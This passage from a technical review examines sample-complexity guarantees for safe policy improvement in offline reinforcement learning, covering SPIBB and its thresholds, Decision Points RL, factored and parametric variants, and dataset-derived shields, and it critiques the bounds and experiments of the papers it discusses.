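The same is true in the other environments. At γ = 0.95, the allowed loss in the nine settings ranges from 28 to 76 times V_max, but the largest possible loss is 2V_max. Subtracting the estimated gain can't close this gap, because the gain can't exceed 2V_max either. On the grid, the threshold would have to be about 780,000, rather than the 27 used in the experiment, for the beta formula to give an allowed loss of 0.4 before subtracting the gain.

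A useful test of a guarantee with δ = 0.1 would count how many of the 1,000 runs lost more than ζ and compare that count with 100. This requires a ζ small enough for a bad policy's loss to exceed it, and so a dataset far larger than any in these experiments. The experiments instead measured how SPIBB behaves at thresholds between 10 and 1,000. The theorems supplied those thresholds, but an experimenter could have learned much the same thing by simply trying 100, 50 and 25 on the grid.

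The allowed loss is much too large, and two thresholds that share it are not necessarily equally safe. The beta interval is an interval for a probability, so its width can't exceed 1, even with no data. On the grid, the L1 bound in Theorem 2 is above 1 for every threshold up to 49. For any of these, the smallest beta threshold with the same allowed loss is zero, and SPIBB with a threshold of zero is Basic RL. If Wienhöft and colleagues had started from N∧ = 20, which Laroche and colleagues found to be safe, their procedure would have replaced it with Basic RL, which both groups found to be unsafe.

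The corresponding limits are 50 for Wet Chicken and 541 for Resource Gathering. The lowest standard thresholds in those experiments, 60 and 600, are only slightly higher. This may be why Wienhöft and colleagues started from such large values, although earlier work on Wet Chicken had found N∧ = 7 to be best. These large values also make the lower thresholds look better by comparison, since nobody tuning SPIBB for performance on Wet Chicken would have chosen 60, let alone 180.

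At such small counts, the observed frequency can also be far from the middle of the beta interval. Suppose an action in Wet Chicken has 10 samples, all with the same outcome. The observed frequency is 1, but the interval for the true probability reaches down to about 0.32, which corresponds to an L1 error of 1.37. The formula allows for an error of at most 0.92 at the threshold of 10.

Resource Gathering shows how the choice of threshold can matter in practice. In the original version of the task, an enemy attacks with probability 0.1 when the agent enters its square. The probability that 12 samples of a move onto that square contain no attack is 0.9¹², or 28%, and in that case the estimated model gives an attack probability of zero. With 43 samples, the probability of seeing no attack is about 1%, and with 600 it is practically zero. The formulas give the same allowed loss for all three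 thresholds before subtracting the gain.

Engelen and colleagues later used the same kind of allowed loss to interpret their results. They ran SPIBB and a variant that pools samples from similar state-action pairs, mostly with N∧ = 200. In three environments, some runs ended below the baseline, and the drops were larger for the variant. They point out that all the drops were within the allowed loss, which for their version of rock-paper-scissors was about 41 at N∧ = 200 and 19 at N∧ = 1,000.

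That game has 20 rounds, each worth 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponent plays one move with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each. The best reply gains 0.1 per round on average and the worst loses 0.1, so every policy's performance lies between −2 and 2. Since no policy can be more than 4 below another, staying within an allowed loss of 19 is not evidence of safety. Engelen and colleagues' more informative result is that the drops became smaller when they raised the threshold from 200 to 1,000.

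One of the three environments with drops was Resource Gathering, where Wienhöft and colleagues had reported no such problem for SPIBB at thresholds as low as 12. The later experiment used a different baseline, which departs from the optimal policy much more often than the earlier paper's description implies. These departures produce more samples of inferior actions, so more state-action pairs can pass the threshold with misleading data. A threshold that was safe with one baseline may therefore be too low with another, even in the same environment.

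## Bounding values instead of the whole model, 2013 to 2024

An operator can compare policies using only the average value of the next state for each state-action pair. Estimating this one number accurately can take far less data than estimating the transition probabilities. From 2012 onward, theorists used this to reduce the dependence of sample bounds on |S| to a logarithm, but only for datasets that cover every pair well. Decision Points RL, a 2024 algorithm, achieves something similar with data from a baseline by changing the policy in fewer places than SPIBB can.

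### One average per pair

In the earlier example of eight attempts to go up on the grid, the average value of the next cell was off by only 0.01, although the L1 error was 0.35. Each sample adds one number to this average, the value of the cell where the agent landed, so it doesn't matter how many cells the agent could have reached.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. Suppose someone fixes a value function V before seeing the data, with values between −V_max and V_max. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the average of V over N sampled next states then differs from its expectation by at most

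V_max · √( 2 · log(2/δ′) / N )

On the grid, with 1,000 samples and a δ′ of 0.001 per state-action pair, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.12, compared with 0.22 from the L1 error. With 10,000 states, four actions and the same 1,000 samples, the L1 bound is 3.7, which excludes nothing, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.16. The Hoeffding bound increases only because δ now has to cover 40,000 pairs.

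The inequality requires a V that doesn't depend on the samples in the average. The baseline's values meet this condition, and so do those of the truly optimal policy, which are unknown but fixed before the data are collected. The values that a planner computes in the estimated model don't meet it, because the planner used the same samples. In the worst case, as with the earlier policy that earns 1 wherever the frequencies are too high, the bound again depends on the number of successors.

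### From the best value to a good policy

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) apply Hoeffding's inequality to the true optimal values. They show that the best performance in the estimated model differs from the best performance in reality by at most γ/(1 − γ) times Hoeffding's bound. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, about 650,000 samples of each state-action pair reduce this error to 0.1.

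An operator needs a policy, though, and a policy's loss can be much larger than the error in the estimates used to choose it. If each action's value may be off by ε, choosing the action with the highest estimate can lose 2ε at every step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 40ε here. Keeping the loss to 0.1 this way would take estimates 40 times as accurate, and so 1,600 times as many samples, about a billion per pair. Theorem 8 of Petrik and colleagues needs only 25 million at this size, even though it uses an L1 bound.

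Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, saved one factor of the horizon by considering variance. Hoeffding's inequality allows for next-state values that swing across their whole range at every step. But the discounted one-step variances along a run add up to the variance of the return, which can't exceed V_max², so the swings can't be that large throughout. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then gives a smaller total error. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that estimating the optimal values to within ε takes a number of samples per pair proportional to

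log(|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where earlier proofs had (1 − γ)⁴. They also gave a matching lower bound, using MDPs whose states mostly lead back to themselves, so that a small error in one probability recurs many times.

This result applies only to values. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, reached the same rate for policies, but Agarwal and colleagues report that this required a total number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|, or about one for every transition probability in the model. Agarwal and colleagues removed this condition, so their theorem can guarantee a good policy from a dataset too small to estimate the model accurately.

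### Leaving out one state

The obstacle was that the optimal values in the estimated model depend on every sample. Agarwal and colleagues remove this dependence for one state at a time, with what statisticians call a leave-one-out argument:

1. Pick a state s and alter the estimated model so that s becomes a dead end with a fixed value u.
2. Compute the optimal values in the altered model. They use no samples from s, so for the actions in s they are as good as fixed in advance, and Bernstein's inequality applies.
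3. If u happens to equal the value of s in the unaltered estimated model, every other state keeps its value too. The altered model then gives exactly the values that the proof needs.
4. Since nobody can know the right u in advance, repeat the argument for a list of evenly spaced guesses. Changing u by some amount changes no state's value by more than that amount, so the nearest guess is close enough.

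The list has about 1/(1 − γ)² guesses, or 400 at γ = 0.95. Dividing the failure probability among them adds about 6 to the logarithm, compared with 69 for the 2^|S| sets of successors when there are 100 states.

The argument works only for a policy that is optimal in the model, because the optimal policy of the altered model doesn't depend on the samples from s, while a policy chosen by inspecting those samples would. So the policy that earns 1 on overestimated cells, which refutes a step in the 2023 proof, doesn't contradict these results.

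In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) replaced the list of guesses with two endpoints. They found an error term that always increases with u, so bounding it at one value of u below the right one and at another above it also bounds it in between. The logarithmic term in their bound is log(|S||A|/δ), up to constants, with no extra dependence on the horizon.

### The optimal rate in samples

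With V_max = 1/(1 − γ), the rate above gives a required count per pair proportional to V_max²/((1 − γ)ζ²) times a logarithm. SPIBB's required count is proportional to V_max²/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times a term that grows with |S|. At γ = 0.95, the better dependence on the horizon alone reduces the required count by a factor of 20.

A large constant offsets much of this gain. The bound in Zurek and Chen's theorem includes a factor of 37², or 1,369. With 100 states and the usual settings, the theorem requires about 30 million samples per pair, slightly more than Theorem 8 does. With 10,000 states, it requires 43 million, while Theorem 8 requires 2.2 billion. Both figures for Zurek and Chen's theorem assume that no reward exceeds 0.05, which makes V_max equal to 1. If one reward can be 1, as on the grid, the theorem as stated requires 400 times as many samples.

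Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound with the same growth rate, after finding gaps in the proof of the one from 2013. The upper bound is therefore optimal up to a constant, which settles how the number of samples needed grows but leaves the number needed for an actual dataset almost entirely open. In the 100-state setting with an allowed loss of 0.0185, the lower bound is about 5 samples per pair on average, and the upper bound is about 880 million. The lower bound is probably far too low.

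### When the baseline collected the data

The guarantees above assume the same number of independent samples for every state-action pair, which a baseline's dataset doesn't provide. SPIBB keeps taking rare actions as often as the baseline did, so its performance in the estimated model depends partly on pairs with perhaps two samples. With so few samples, Hoeffding's inequality rules out no error. A leave-one-out argument can make values independent of the samples, but it doesn't add samples for rare pairs. The options in Laroche and colleagues' proof do handle rare pairs. One could try applying a leave-one-out argument to those options, but none of these papers does so.

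Theories of learning from fixed datasets often assume instead that the data cover state-action pairs well enough. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the common version of this assumption, concentrability, which limits the ratio of how often any policy could visit a pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. The guarantee weakens as this ratio grows. If a pair makes up one in 10,000 transitions and some policy could spend a tenth of its time there, the ratio is at least 1,000. If the baseline never takes an action that another policy could take, the ratio is infinite.

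A 2023 bound by Byeongchan Kim and Min-Hwan Oh, restated by Sharma and colleagues, uses the counts directly. Their method lowers the rewards of rarely sampled pairs, and the bound averages the errors of all pairs, weighted by how often the baseline visits them in the estimated model. Pairs that the baseline hardly visits therefore add little, and |S| appears only in a logarithm. But the bound's factor of V_max/(1 − γ)² is larger than SPIBB's V_max/(1 − γ). With 100 states and equal counts for all pairs, the bound would require about 240 million samples of each pair, more than twice as many as SPIBB's.

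### Decision Points RL

Sharma and colleagues' own algorithm, Decision Points RL, considers an action in a state only if it meets two conditions:

- The dataset contains the pair at least N∧ times.
- The average return after taking the action there is at least as high as the average return after visiting the state.

The algorithm computes both averages directly from the recorded runs. For each run that visits the state, it adds up the discounted rewards from the first visit to the end of the run. It also adds them up from the first time the run takes the action in that state. This requires no estimated model, and the states that follow can be rare, because the algorithm uses only the total.

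A state where at least one action meets both conditions is a decision point. In every other state, the algorithm outputs "defer", and whoever ran the baseline decides as before. The algorithm never needs the baseline's probabilities. SPIBB has to copy them, and nobody can write them down when the baseline is a group of doctors.

Several actions may qualify at the same decision point. To choose among them, the algorithm builds a smaller model that contains only the decision points. It uses the recorded runs to estimate which decision point comes next, how many steps it takes to get there, and how much reward is collected on the way. It then computes the best policy in this model.

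With N∧ set anywhere from 3 to 80, only the standard treatment has enough patients after the clinic has treated 100. Its success rate of 60% is higher than the overall rate, which is probably near 54%, so Decision Points RL gives it to everyone, whereas SPIBB had to return the baseline. Decision Points RL would defer only if treatment succeeded for at least 13 of the 20 patients on other treatments, which has a probability of about 0.13%.

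Dropping the ten rare treatments is reasonable here, even though nobody knows how good each one is, because the standard treatment has to match an overall average that includes their patients' results. Those results are weighted by how often the baseline uses each treatment. The SPIBB variant that drops rare actions has no such check, because it evaluates each one from its own few samples.

### Why the number of states drops out

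If the new policy makes only the first decision of a run and the baseline makes the rest, the gain over the baseline is the advantage of the first action, meaning its value minus the value of the state, both under the baseline. If the new policy makes the first two decisions, the gain also includes the advantage of the second action, discounted once. Extending this to every decision gives the performance difference lemma: the new policy's performance minus the baseline's is the expected sum of discounted advantages along runs of the new policy.

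Deferring to the baseline has an expected advantage of zero, so if every action the algorithm chooses has a true advantage of at least −ε, the new policy loses at most ε/(1 − γ) relative to the baseline.

These advantages involve only the baseline's values, which were fixed before the data were collected. Each is a difference between two average returns, so the proof only has to bound one number for each pair. It doesn't have to cover sets of successors or exclude any states. The number of possible policies doesn't matter either, because the bound holds for any choice among the qualifying actions, including a bad choice based on the smaller model.

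Theorem 1 of Sharma and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

ζ = (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( log(C(N∧)/δ) / N∧ )

where C(N∧) is the number of pairs that occur at least N∧ times. Solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(C(N∧)/δ)

With 100 states and four actions, C can't exceed 400. At C = 400, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the threshold is about 332,000. The next table compares it with the earlier results, assuming that every pair reaches the threshold:

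| States | SPIBB (Theorem 2) | Zurek and Chen | Decision Points RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 30 million | 332,000 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 43 million | 516,000 |

Zurek and Chen's theorem requires these counts for every pair, the other two only for the pairs that the algorithm may change.

### A different guarantee for a different algorithm

At 100 states, Decision Points RL needs about 300 times fewer samples than SPIBB, and about 48 times fewer than the beta-based threshold of Wienhöft and colleagues. The factor of 300 is the product of 32 from the constants and 9.4 from the logarithm. Some of the 32 comes from Sharma and colleagues' narrower assumption that rewards are non-negative, as they are on the grid. If returns can fall to −V_max, the same proof requires four times as many samples, about 1.3 million.

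None of this lowers the threshold for SPIBB, which may choose actions that the lemma doesn't cover. Suppose a drug helps only if the doctor later reduces the dose of another one, and the baseline rarely does so. Under the baseline, patients who get the drug do worse than average, so Decision Points RL rejects it. SPIBB evaluates whole policies and could adopt both changes together, given enough samples of each. It therefore needs a guarantee that covers such combinations, which Decision Points RL doesn't need because it excludes them.

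SPIBB's formula also subtracts the estimated gain. Theorem 1 uses only the fact that the estimated advantages aren't negative, so its bound doesn't improve when they are large.

### Which parts of the proof need repair

The proof adds up failure probabilities over the C(N∧) pairs above the threshold as if those pairs were fixed in advance, but the same data determine both which pairs are included and the returns. Replacing C(N∧) with |S||A| fixes this, because the set of all pairs doesn't depend on the data. The earlier figure of 332,000 doesn't change, since it already counts all 400 pairs. With 10,000 states and only 400 pairs above the threshold, however, the correction raises the requirement from 332,000 to 516,000. Contrary to the original claim, the corrected bound depends on the number of states and actions, though only logarithmically.

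The repaired version bounds the error of each state-action pair separately, without using options. An operator could therefore try many values of N∧ on the same dataset without dividing δ among them, whereas SPIBB's theorem would require that division.

A smaller problem concerns the two averages, which share some runs. The proof splits their returns into independent pieces and treats the set of runs that contain the action as given, although that set is random and affects the expected average for the state. Bounding the two averages separately with Hoeffding's inequality avoids the question and raises the requirement to at most 719,000. Both versions use one return per run, so N∧ has to count runs that contain the pair, and repeated visits within a run don't help. (The last line of the printed proof has 2N∧ where the theorem has N∧, but the steps before it support only the theorem's version.)

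### Limiting the number of changes

Most of the remaining requirement comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 at γ = 0.95. This factor covers the case where the new policy makes a slightly bad choice at every step. An algorithm that usually defers to the baseline can't do that, but Theorem 1 doesn't account for how often it defers.

By the lemma, if the operator allows at most one departure from the baseline per run and follows the baseline for the rest of that run, only one advantage can be negative, so the loss is at most ε instead of 20ε. The threshold falls from 332,000 to about 830, or to about 1,800 with the separate bounds for the two averages. With up to five departures per run, it would be about 21,000 by the paper's formula. Sharma and colleagues don't propose such a cap, and it would also limit the improvement. But some operators have a few thousand recorded runs per action.

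*Policy Learning with Abstention* also lets a policy defer, here on treatment decisions. Its algorithm finds a set of near-optimal policies and uses their disagreements to decide where to abstain. The regret bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n data points, so halving it takes twice the data, whereas halving the allowed loss in Theorem 1 takes four times the data.

### Experiments with thresholds from 5 to 50

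Sharma and colleagues compared their algorithm, Decision Points RL, with SPIBB, PQI and CQL. PQI penalizes actions whose values are uncertain, and CQL keeps the new policy close to the recorded actions. In a small artificial MDP, the best first action led to many good states, each of which the baseline had rarely visited. PQI avoided this action even with fairly large datasets because it penalized the rare states. Decision Points RL only had to average the returns that followed the action. In another MDP, eight of ten actions were very bad but rare, and neither CQL nor SPIBB consistently learned a safe policy.

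The gridworld experiment used a ten-by-ten grid, with 100 states and four actions. The baseline was a "careless" expert that acted optimally except in a few cells, where it chose the worst action with probability 0.9. Sharma and colleagues drew 500 random datasets, each with 10 to 500 runs, and found that N∧ = 20 worked well for every method that uses a threshold. Decision Points RL had a better CVaR than the other methods and a similar mean. SPIBB's CVaR fell when it had to estimate the baseline's probabilities from the data, which would often be necessary in practice.

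Sharma and colleagues say their algorithm does best when the baseline has a few serious mistakes, which suits an algorithm that makes a few changes. Their theorem doesn't explain this result, because at N∧ = 20 and γ = 0.95 its bound on the loss is roughly 7 to 13 times V_max, depending on how many pairs qualify, and no loss can exceed V_max. With 400 qualifying pairs, the bound doesn't fall below V_max until N∧ reaches about 3,300.

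For continuous states, the algorithm counts recorded states within a chosen distance of the current one. It then takes the qualifying action with the highest average return, without planning several changes together. The guarantee includes an extra term for the error from treating neighboring states as the same.

Sharma and colleagues tested this version on five Atari games with 100,000 samples per game, and it learned good policies in all of them. Its best threshold was 5 in every game, while SPIBB's best thresholds ranged from 5 to 30. The main text describes the baseline as an expert that takes the worst action half the time, but the appendix describes it as a mix of a fully trained policy and a partly trained one. Each evaluation covered only 20 episodes, too few to reveal rare failures.

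The last experiment used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each state had 29 features, and the 16 actions combined four levels of intravenous fluid with four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The training data contained 28,944 transitions from 500 patient trajectories. At N∧ = 50, Decision Points RL deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, leaving so few changes that a doctor could review them. It was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions.

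That estimate came from 1,000 other trajectories, but these all followed the clinicians' decisions, so Sharma and colleagues had to model the clinicians' behavior to evaluate the new policy. They expected these models to be imperfect in parts of the state space. The theorem's bound is too loose to compensate, since at γ = 0.95 and N∧ = 50 it allows a loss of at least three times V_max.

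## Sharing samples and removing actions, 2019 to 2026

Decision Points RL needs fewer samples because it changes the policy in fewer places. An operator who keeps SPIBB can also reach its threshold with fewer samples by supplying facts about the environment that the dataset doesn't contain. If two state-action pairs follow the same probabilities, a sample of either can count toward both. If an action is certain to be bad, SPIBB needs no samples of it.

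### States made of several variables

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, adapted SPIBB to problems whose states combine several variables. One test problem is SysAdmin, in which an administrator looks after eight machines connected in a ring. Each machine is either working or down, so there are 2⁸ = 256 states. The nine actions are to reboot one of the machines or to do nothing. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, call this a classic factored problem, because a machine's chance of failing depends only on its own status and that of its neighbors.

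Standard SPIBB ignores this and estimates a separate distribution over 256 next states for each of the 2,304 state-action pairs, which gives 587,520 unknown numbers. The factored version estimates each machine separately. A machine and its two neighbors can be in 2³ = 8 configurations, so with eight machines and nine actions there are 576 distributions. Each has two outcomes and therefore one unknown number, for a total of 576.

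Factored SPIBB frees a state-action pair when every distribution that the pair depends on has enough samples. For variable i, the required count is

m_i = (2|X|² / ε²) · log(|Q| · 2^|Dom(X_i)| / δ)

Here |X| is the number of variables, |Q| the number of distributions to estimate, |Dom(X_i)| the number of values that variable i can take, and ε the L1 error allowed for the next state as a whole. The corresponding count for standard SPIBB is (2/ε²) · log(|S||A|2^|S|/δ). The factor |X|² comes from estimating the next state in parts, whose errors can add up. Each part may therefore have an error of only ε/|X|, which with eight variables takes 64 times as many samples as an error of ε would.

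With eight machines and δ = 0.1, the factored threshold is 3.4 times higher than the standard one but takes less data to reach. A sample counts toward a machine's distribution regardless of the states of the five machines outside its neighborhood, which have 32 possible configurations. If all states occurred equally often, each distribution would collect 32 times as many samples as a single state-action pair, so the dataset could be about nine times smaller. With 20 machines, the factored threshold itself is about 150 times lower than the standard one, and each distribution pools samples from 131,072 states.

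Simão and Spaan describe their bound as linear in the number of parameters. This refers to the total amount of data, since |Q| appears only inside the logarithm of each threshold.

This reduction in samples requires every variable to depend on only a few others. Simão and Spaan also give the example of heating three rooms, where the first room's next temperature doesn't depend on the third room's. If the rooms are in a row, however, the middle room's next temperature depends on all three current temperatures. Each combination of those temperatures is observed only as often as the full state, so no state-action pair becomes free of the baseline constraint any sooner.

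The safety proof, like the proof of the 2023 bounds, covers only options that end after one step. After two steps, the machines are no longer independent, because a machine that fails in the first step makes both its neighbors more likely to fail in the second.

### Fewer trajectories, and a deterministic baseline

In their experiments, Simão and Spaan searched for the lowest threshold that kept each algorithm safe. For SysAdmin, this was 50 for standard SPIBB and 10 for the factored version. At a count of 10, the formula bounds the L1 error by 11.3, but the L1 error can never exceed 2, so the theory doesn't explain these thresholds either.

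Their other problem was Taxi, which has 500 states and in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The thresholds there were 10 for the standard version and 20 for the factored one. The next table gives the results with 50 trajectories over 1,000 repetitions. All but the worst 1% of runs did better than the figure in the last column:

| Algorithm | Mean performance | 1% quantile |
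|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| Basic RL | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Factored Basic RL | 5.6 | −4.7 |

Factored SPIBB began to improve on the baseline with 20 trajectories, while standard SPIBB needed at least 50. With 50 trajectories, the factored model was already accurate enough that Basic RL using it outperformed factored SPIBB, even in bad runs. Copying the baseline helped only with the smallest datasets, where both forms of Basic RL returned policies worse than the baseline.

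The factored version can also improve a deterministic baseline, which standard SPIBB never can. If the baseline never reboots machine 3 in one state but does in others, the samples from those other states may together cover every local configuration in the first state, and the algorithm can then predict what the reboot would do there. Simão and Spaan tested this on SysAdmin with a baseline that always took the second-best action, and only the factored algorithms improved on it.

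Simão and Spaan's *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, also from 2019, handles the case where the operator doesn't know which variables affect which. The algorithm learns this from the dataset, given an upper limit on how many variables can affect any one variable. The more successful of the paper's two methods lists every possible set of influences on a variable and uses each set to predict that variable's next value. When the predictions from two sets have differed often enough, it discards the set with the larger squared error.

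In a stock-trading problem, SPIBB needed about 10,000 trajectories to find the optimal policy, compared with about 200 when using the learned structure and about 50 when using the true structure. In Taxi, learning the structure gave no benefit and made the algorithm slightly more cautious than standard SPIBB. These experiments had only 50 repetitions, so they provide little evidence about failures that occur in 1% of datasets.

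Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, extended the factored approach to teams of agents. Schnitzer and colleagues use factored models without a baseline. They compute a range of possible probabilities for each variable and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance. Suppose one machine works with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits gives a range for each of the four joint outcomes, but those ranges allow a model in which the second machine works 42% of the time, above its 30% limit. Schnitzer and colleagues add constraints that exclude many such impossible models, which makes the guaranteed performance less pessimistic.

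### Pooling pairs with the same probabilities

In Parametric SPIBB, from Engelen and colleagues, the operator supplies a different kind of knowledge by labeling each transition with a formula whose value may be unknown. In their version of the grid, a move goes in the chosen direction with probability p and in each other direction with probability (1 − p)/3. State-action pairs with the same set of labels pool their counts, and SPIBB compares the pooled count with N∧.

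Suppose N∧ is 200 and the dataset contains 80 attempts to go up from each of three cells:

| Cell | Attempts | Went up | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 58 | 0.725 |
| B | 80 | 63 | 0.788 |
| C | 80 | 59 | 0.738 |
| Pooled | 240 | 180 | 0.750 |

Standard SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probability of going up in all three cells. Parametric SPIBB can change that probability in all three, using 0.75 as its estimate of p. If p is 0.75, pooling the samples reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.048 for a single cell to 0.028.

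The grid has 100 state-action pairs. If they all had the same labels, 200 transitions would be enough to free every pair from the baseline, while standard SPIBB would need at least 20,000. The other three directions share a label, so Engelen and colleagues merge them into an auxiliary state like those in the 2023 rewriting. Here the merge does remove unknowns, because the operator knows that the later split among the three directions is even.

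The algorithm pools samples from two actions only if their whole sets of labels match. If one action has two outcomes with probabilities x and 1 − x, and another has three with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y, the algorithm doesn't use samples of one to estimate x for the other, because separate estimates of x and y might not form a valid distribution.

The labels also have to be right. If cell C were more slippery than the others, with a true probability of going up of 0.4, the pooled estimate would settle near 0.63 with equal counts, however much data the operator collected. The guarantee does not cover this error.

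### Removing actions without data

Engelen and colleagues' other method removes actions before SPIBB uses the dataset. It treats chance as a player in a game and computes two values for each state: the antagonistic value, which is the most the agent can get if every random outcome goes against it, and the cooperative value, which is the most it can get if every outcome goes its way. If the best possible result of an action is below the state's antagonistic value, no optimal policy uses that action.

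In the paper's example, with γ = 0.95, the agent can guarantee a return of at least 0 from the initial state. Action c leads to one of two states, and from either the agent eventually loses 10 at every step forever, which is worth −10/0.05 = −200. At best, choosing c is worth −1 + 0.95 × (−191), or about −182. This is below the guaranteed return of 0, so the method removes c.

The method can also remove action b in the same state. The best possible result of b is exactly 0, while action a guarantees at least 0 and is certain to lead eventually to a transition that guarantees more, so the expected return of a is above 0.

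The calculation uses only the rewards and the list of possible transitions. Otherwise, SPIBB would keep taking c as often as the baseline does until c had N∧ samples. If the baseline chooses c 5% of the time, SPIBB would lose at least 9 per visit to the state compared with the secure alternative.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that removing an action improves the baseline. If the removed action's probability goes to a worse action, performance can fall.

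Few actions are bad enough for this test to remove. On the slippery grid, the method removes none. Bad luck could keep the agent from the goal forever, so every antagonistic value is 0, but with good luck any move can still lead to the goal.

A more exact version compares the formulas themselves. If the choice between two actions comes down to p against p², the action with p² is worse for every p between 0 and 1, even though the two ranges of possible values overlap. Engelen and colleagues gave such comparisons to solvers, programs that check whether any values can satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. For a single state-action pair on the grid, Z3 took six hours to establish that the pair could not be removed, and cvc5 found no answer within the 12-hour limit. At six hours per pair, the whole grid would take 25 days. They call the method impractical at present, though they used default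 settings and think a better encoding might help.

### Large savings and worse bad runs

Engelen and colleagues tested pooling and game-based pruning in five environments, with 1,024 repetitions and N∧ = 200:

| Environment | States | Actions | Unknown parameters | What reduced the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 | 4 | 1 | pooling |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | pooling |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | pruning |
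| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | pooling |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | both |

Pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in rock-paper-scissors, and pruning cut it by a factor of about 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man. Using both in Taxi gave the largest reduction.

The savings are so large partly because these environments have few unknowns for their size. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's next move depends only on the player's previous one. Nearly 4,000 state-action pairs therefore share about three distributions, and a sample from playing rock is as useful for estimating the outcome of paper as a sample from playing paper.

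Pooling also lets one wrong estimate affect many state-action pairs. Engelen and colleagues use this to explain why the worst runs with pooling in Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors fell further below the baseline than those with standard SPIBB.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent slightly favors paper after the player's rock, so the best reply is scissors. If only the current round is considered, there is about a 17% chance of choosing the wrong reply from 200 pooled samples. The policy then repeats the mistake after every rock, whatever the round or score. With 1,000 samples the chance is about 1%, which fits the smaller drops at that threshold.

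A threshold that works for single pairs may be too low for a pool. If three separate pairs each just meet a threshold of 200, they have 600 samples between them, and their errors can partly cancel. A pool of three pairs meets the same threshold with only 200 samples in total. An operator can usually set a higher threshold for a large pool because it fills quickly.

Engelen and colleagues write that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to perform at least as well as standard SPIBB, but the worst runs in their experiments contradict this. They also argue that pooling leaves the safety proof unchanged because it only merges identical experiments. That is true of single steps but not of options. In the three-cell example, an option that starts with "up" in cell A may continue through rare actions nearby, and the dataset has only 80 samples of where it ends.

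The allowed loss in Taxi, about 2,895 at δ = 0.05, is as uninformative as the 41 and 19 in rock-paper-scissors. At N∧ = 200, the Taxi formula exceeds the largest possible loss for any discount factor above 0.25.

### A shield from the same dataset

Pruning removes actions that can't be optimal. Galesloot and colleagues instead remove actions that may be dangerous, using a "shield", a rule that limits which actions a policy may choose. Earlier shields required a reliable model of the danger, but theirs comes from the dataset that SPIBB uses. The operator must also say which states are unsafe, which states are targets and which transitions are possible. The algorithm then takes three steps:

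1. It computes an interval for each transition probability with Hoeffding's inequality, so that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 90%.
2. For each action, it finds the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. It removes every action for which this chance is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk that the operator accepts.

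If the baseline uses a removed action, the remaining actions in that state share its probability equally. SPIBB then runs as usual, with this shielded baseline in place of the original.

Frozen Lake, one of the four test problems, is an eight-by-eight grid with holes in the ice, where a move can also slip to either side. With 64 states, four actions and three outcomes per move, each interval extends about 2.2/√N on either side of the estimated probability. With fewer than five samples, the interval covers every probability from 0 to 1. If an action leads straight to the goal 95% of the time and into a hole otherwise, then at θ = 0.2 the lower end of the interval has to be above 0.8, which takes about 215 samples. Longer routes need more samples because the worst case applies at every step. Even so, a guarantee about a short route needs far fewer samples than SPIBB's performance guarantee,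 which needs millions.

Galesloot and colleagues center their intervals on estimates that include artificial samples, four per outcome in Frozen Lake, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to plain frequencies. Centering the intervals on those frequencies would fix this technical flaw.

### Avoiding unsafe states and matching the baseline

The shield's safety guarantee doesn't require a safe baseline. With probability at least 90%, every action that the shield allows leaves the agent able to reach a target safely with probability at least 1 − θ. However, the agent may keep taking risks instead. Suppose a route has ten steps, and at each one the agent can take a shortcut with a 15% risk of falling into a hole or go around the hole safely. At θ = 0.2, the shield allows every shortcut, since an agent that takes one and avoids the rest survives with probability 0.85. A policy that takes all ten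 survives with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores past risk, which keeps the computation manageable.

After shielding, SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy's total return with that of the shielded baseline. If the shield blocks a high-return action that carries a small risk, the shielded baseline may have a lower return than the original, and so may the new policy. In their experiments, Galesloot and colleagues used N∧ = 7 for Wet Chicken and N∧ = 3 for the other three problems, and these thresholds are also too low for the guarantee to be informative. For Frozen Lake, Theorem 2 then allows a loss of about 475 times V_max before subtracting the estimated gain.

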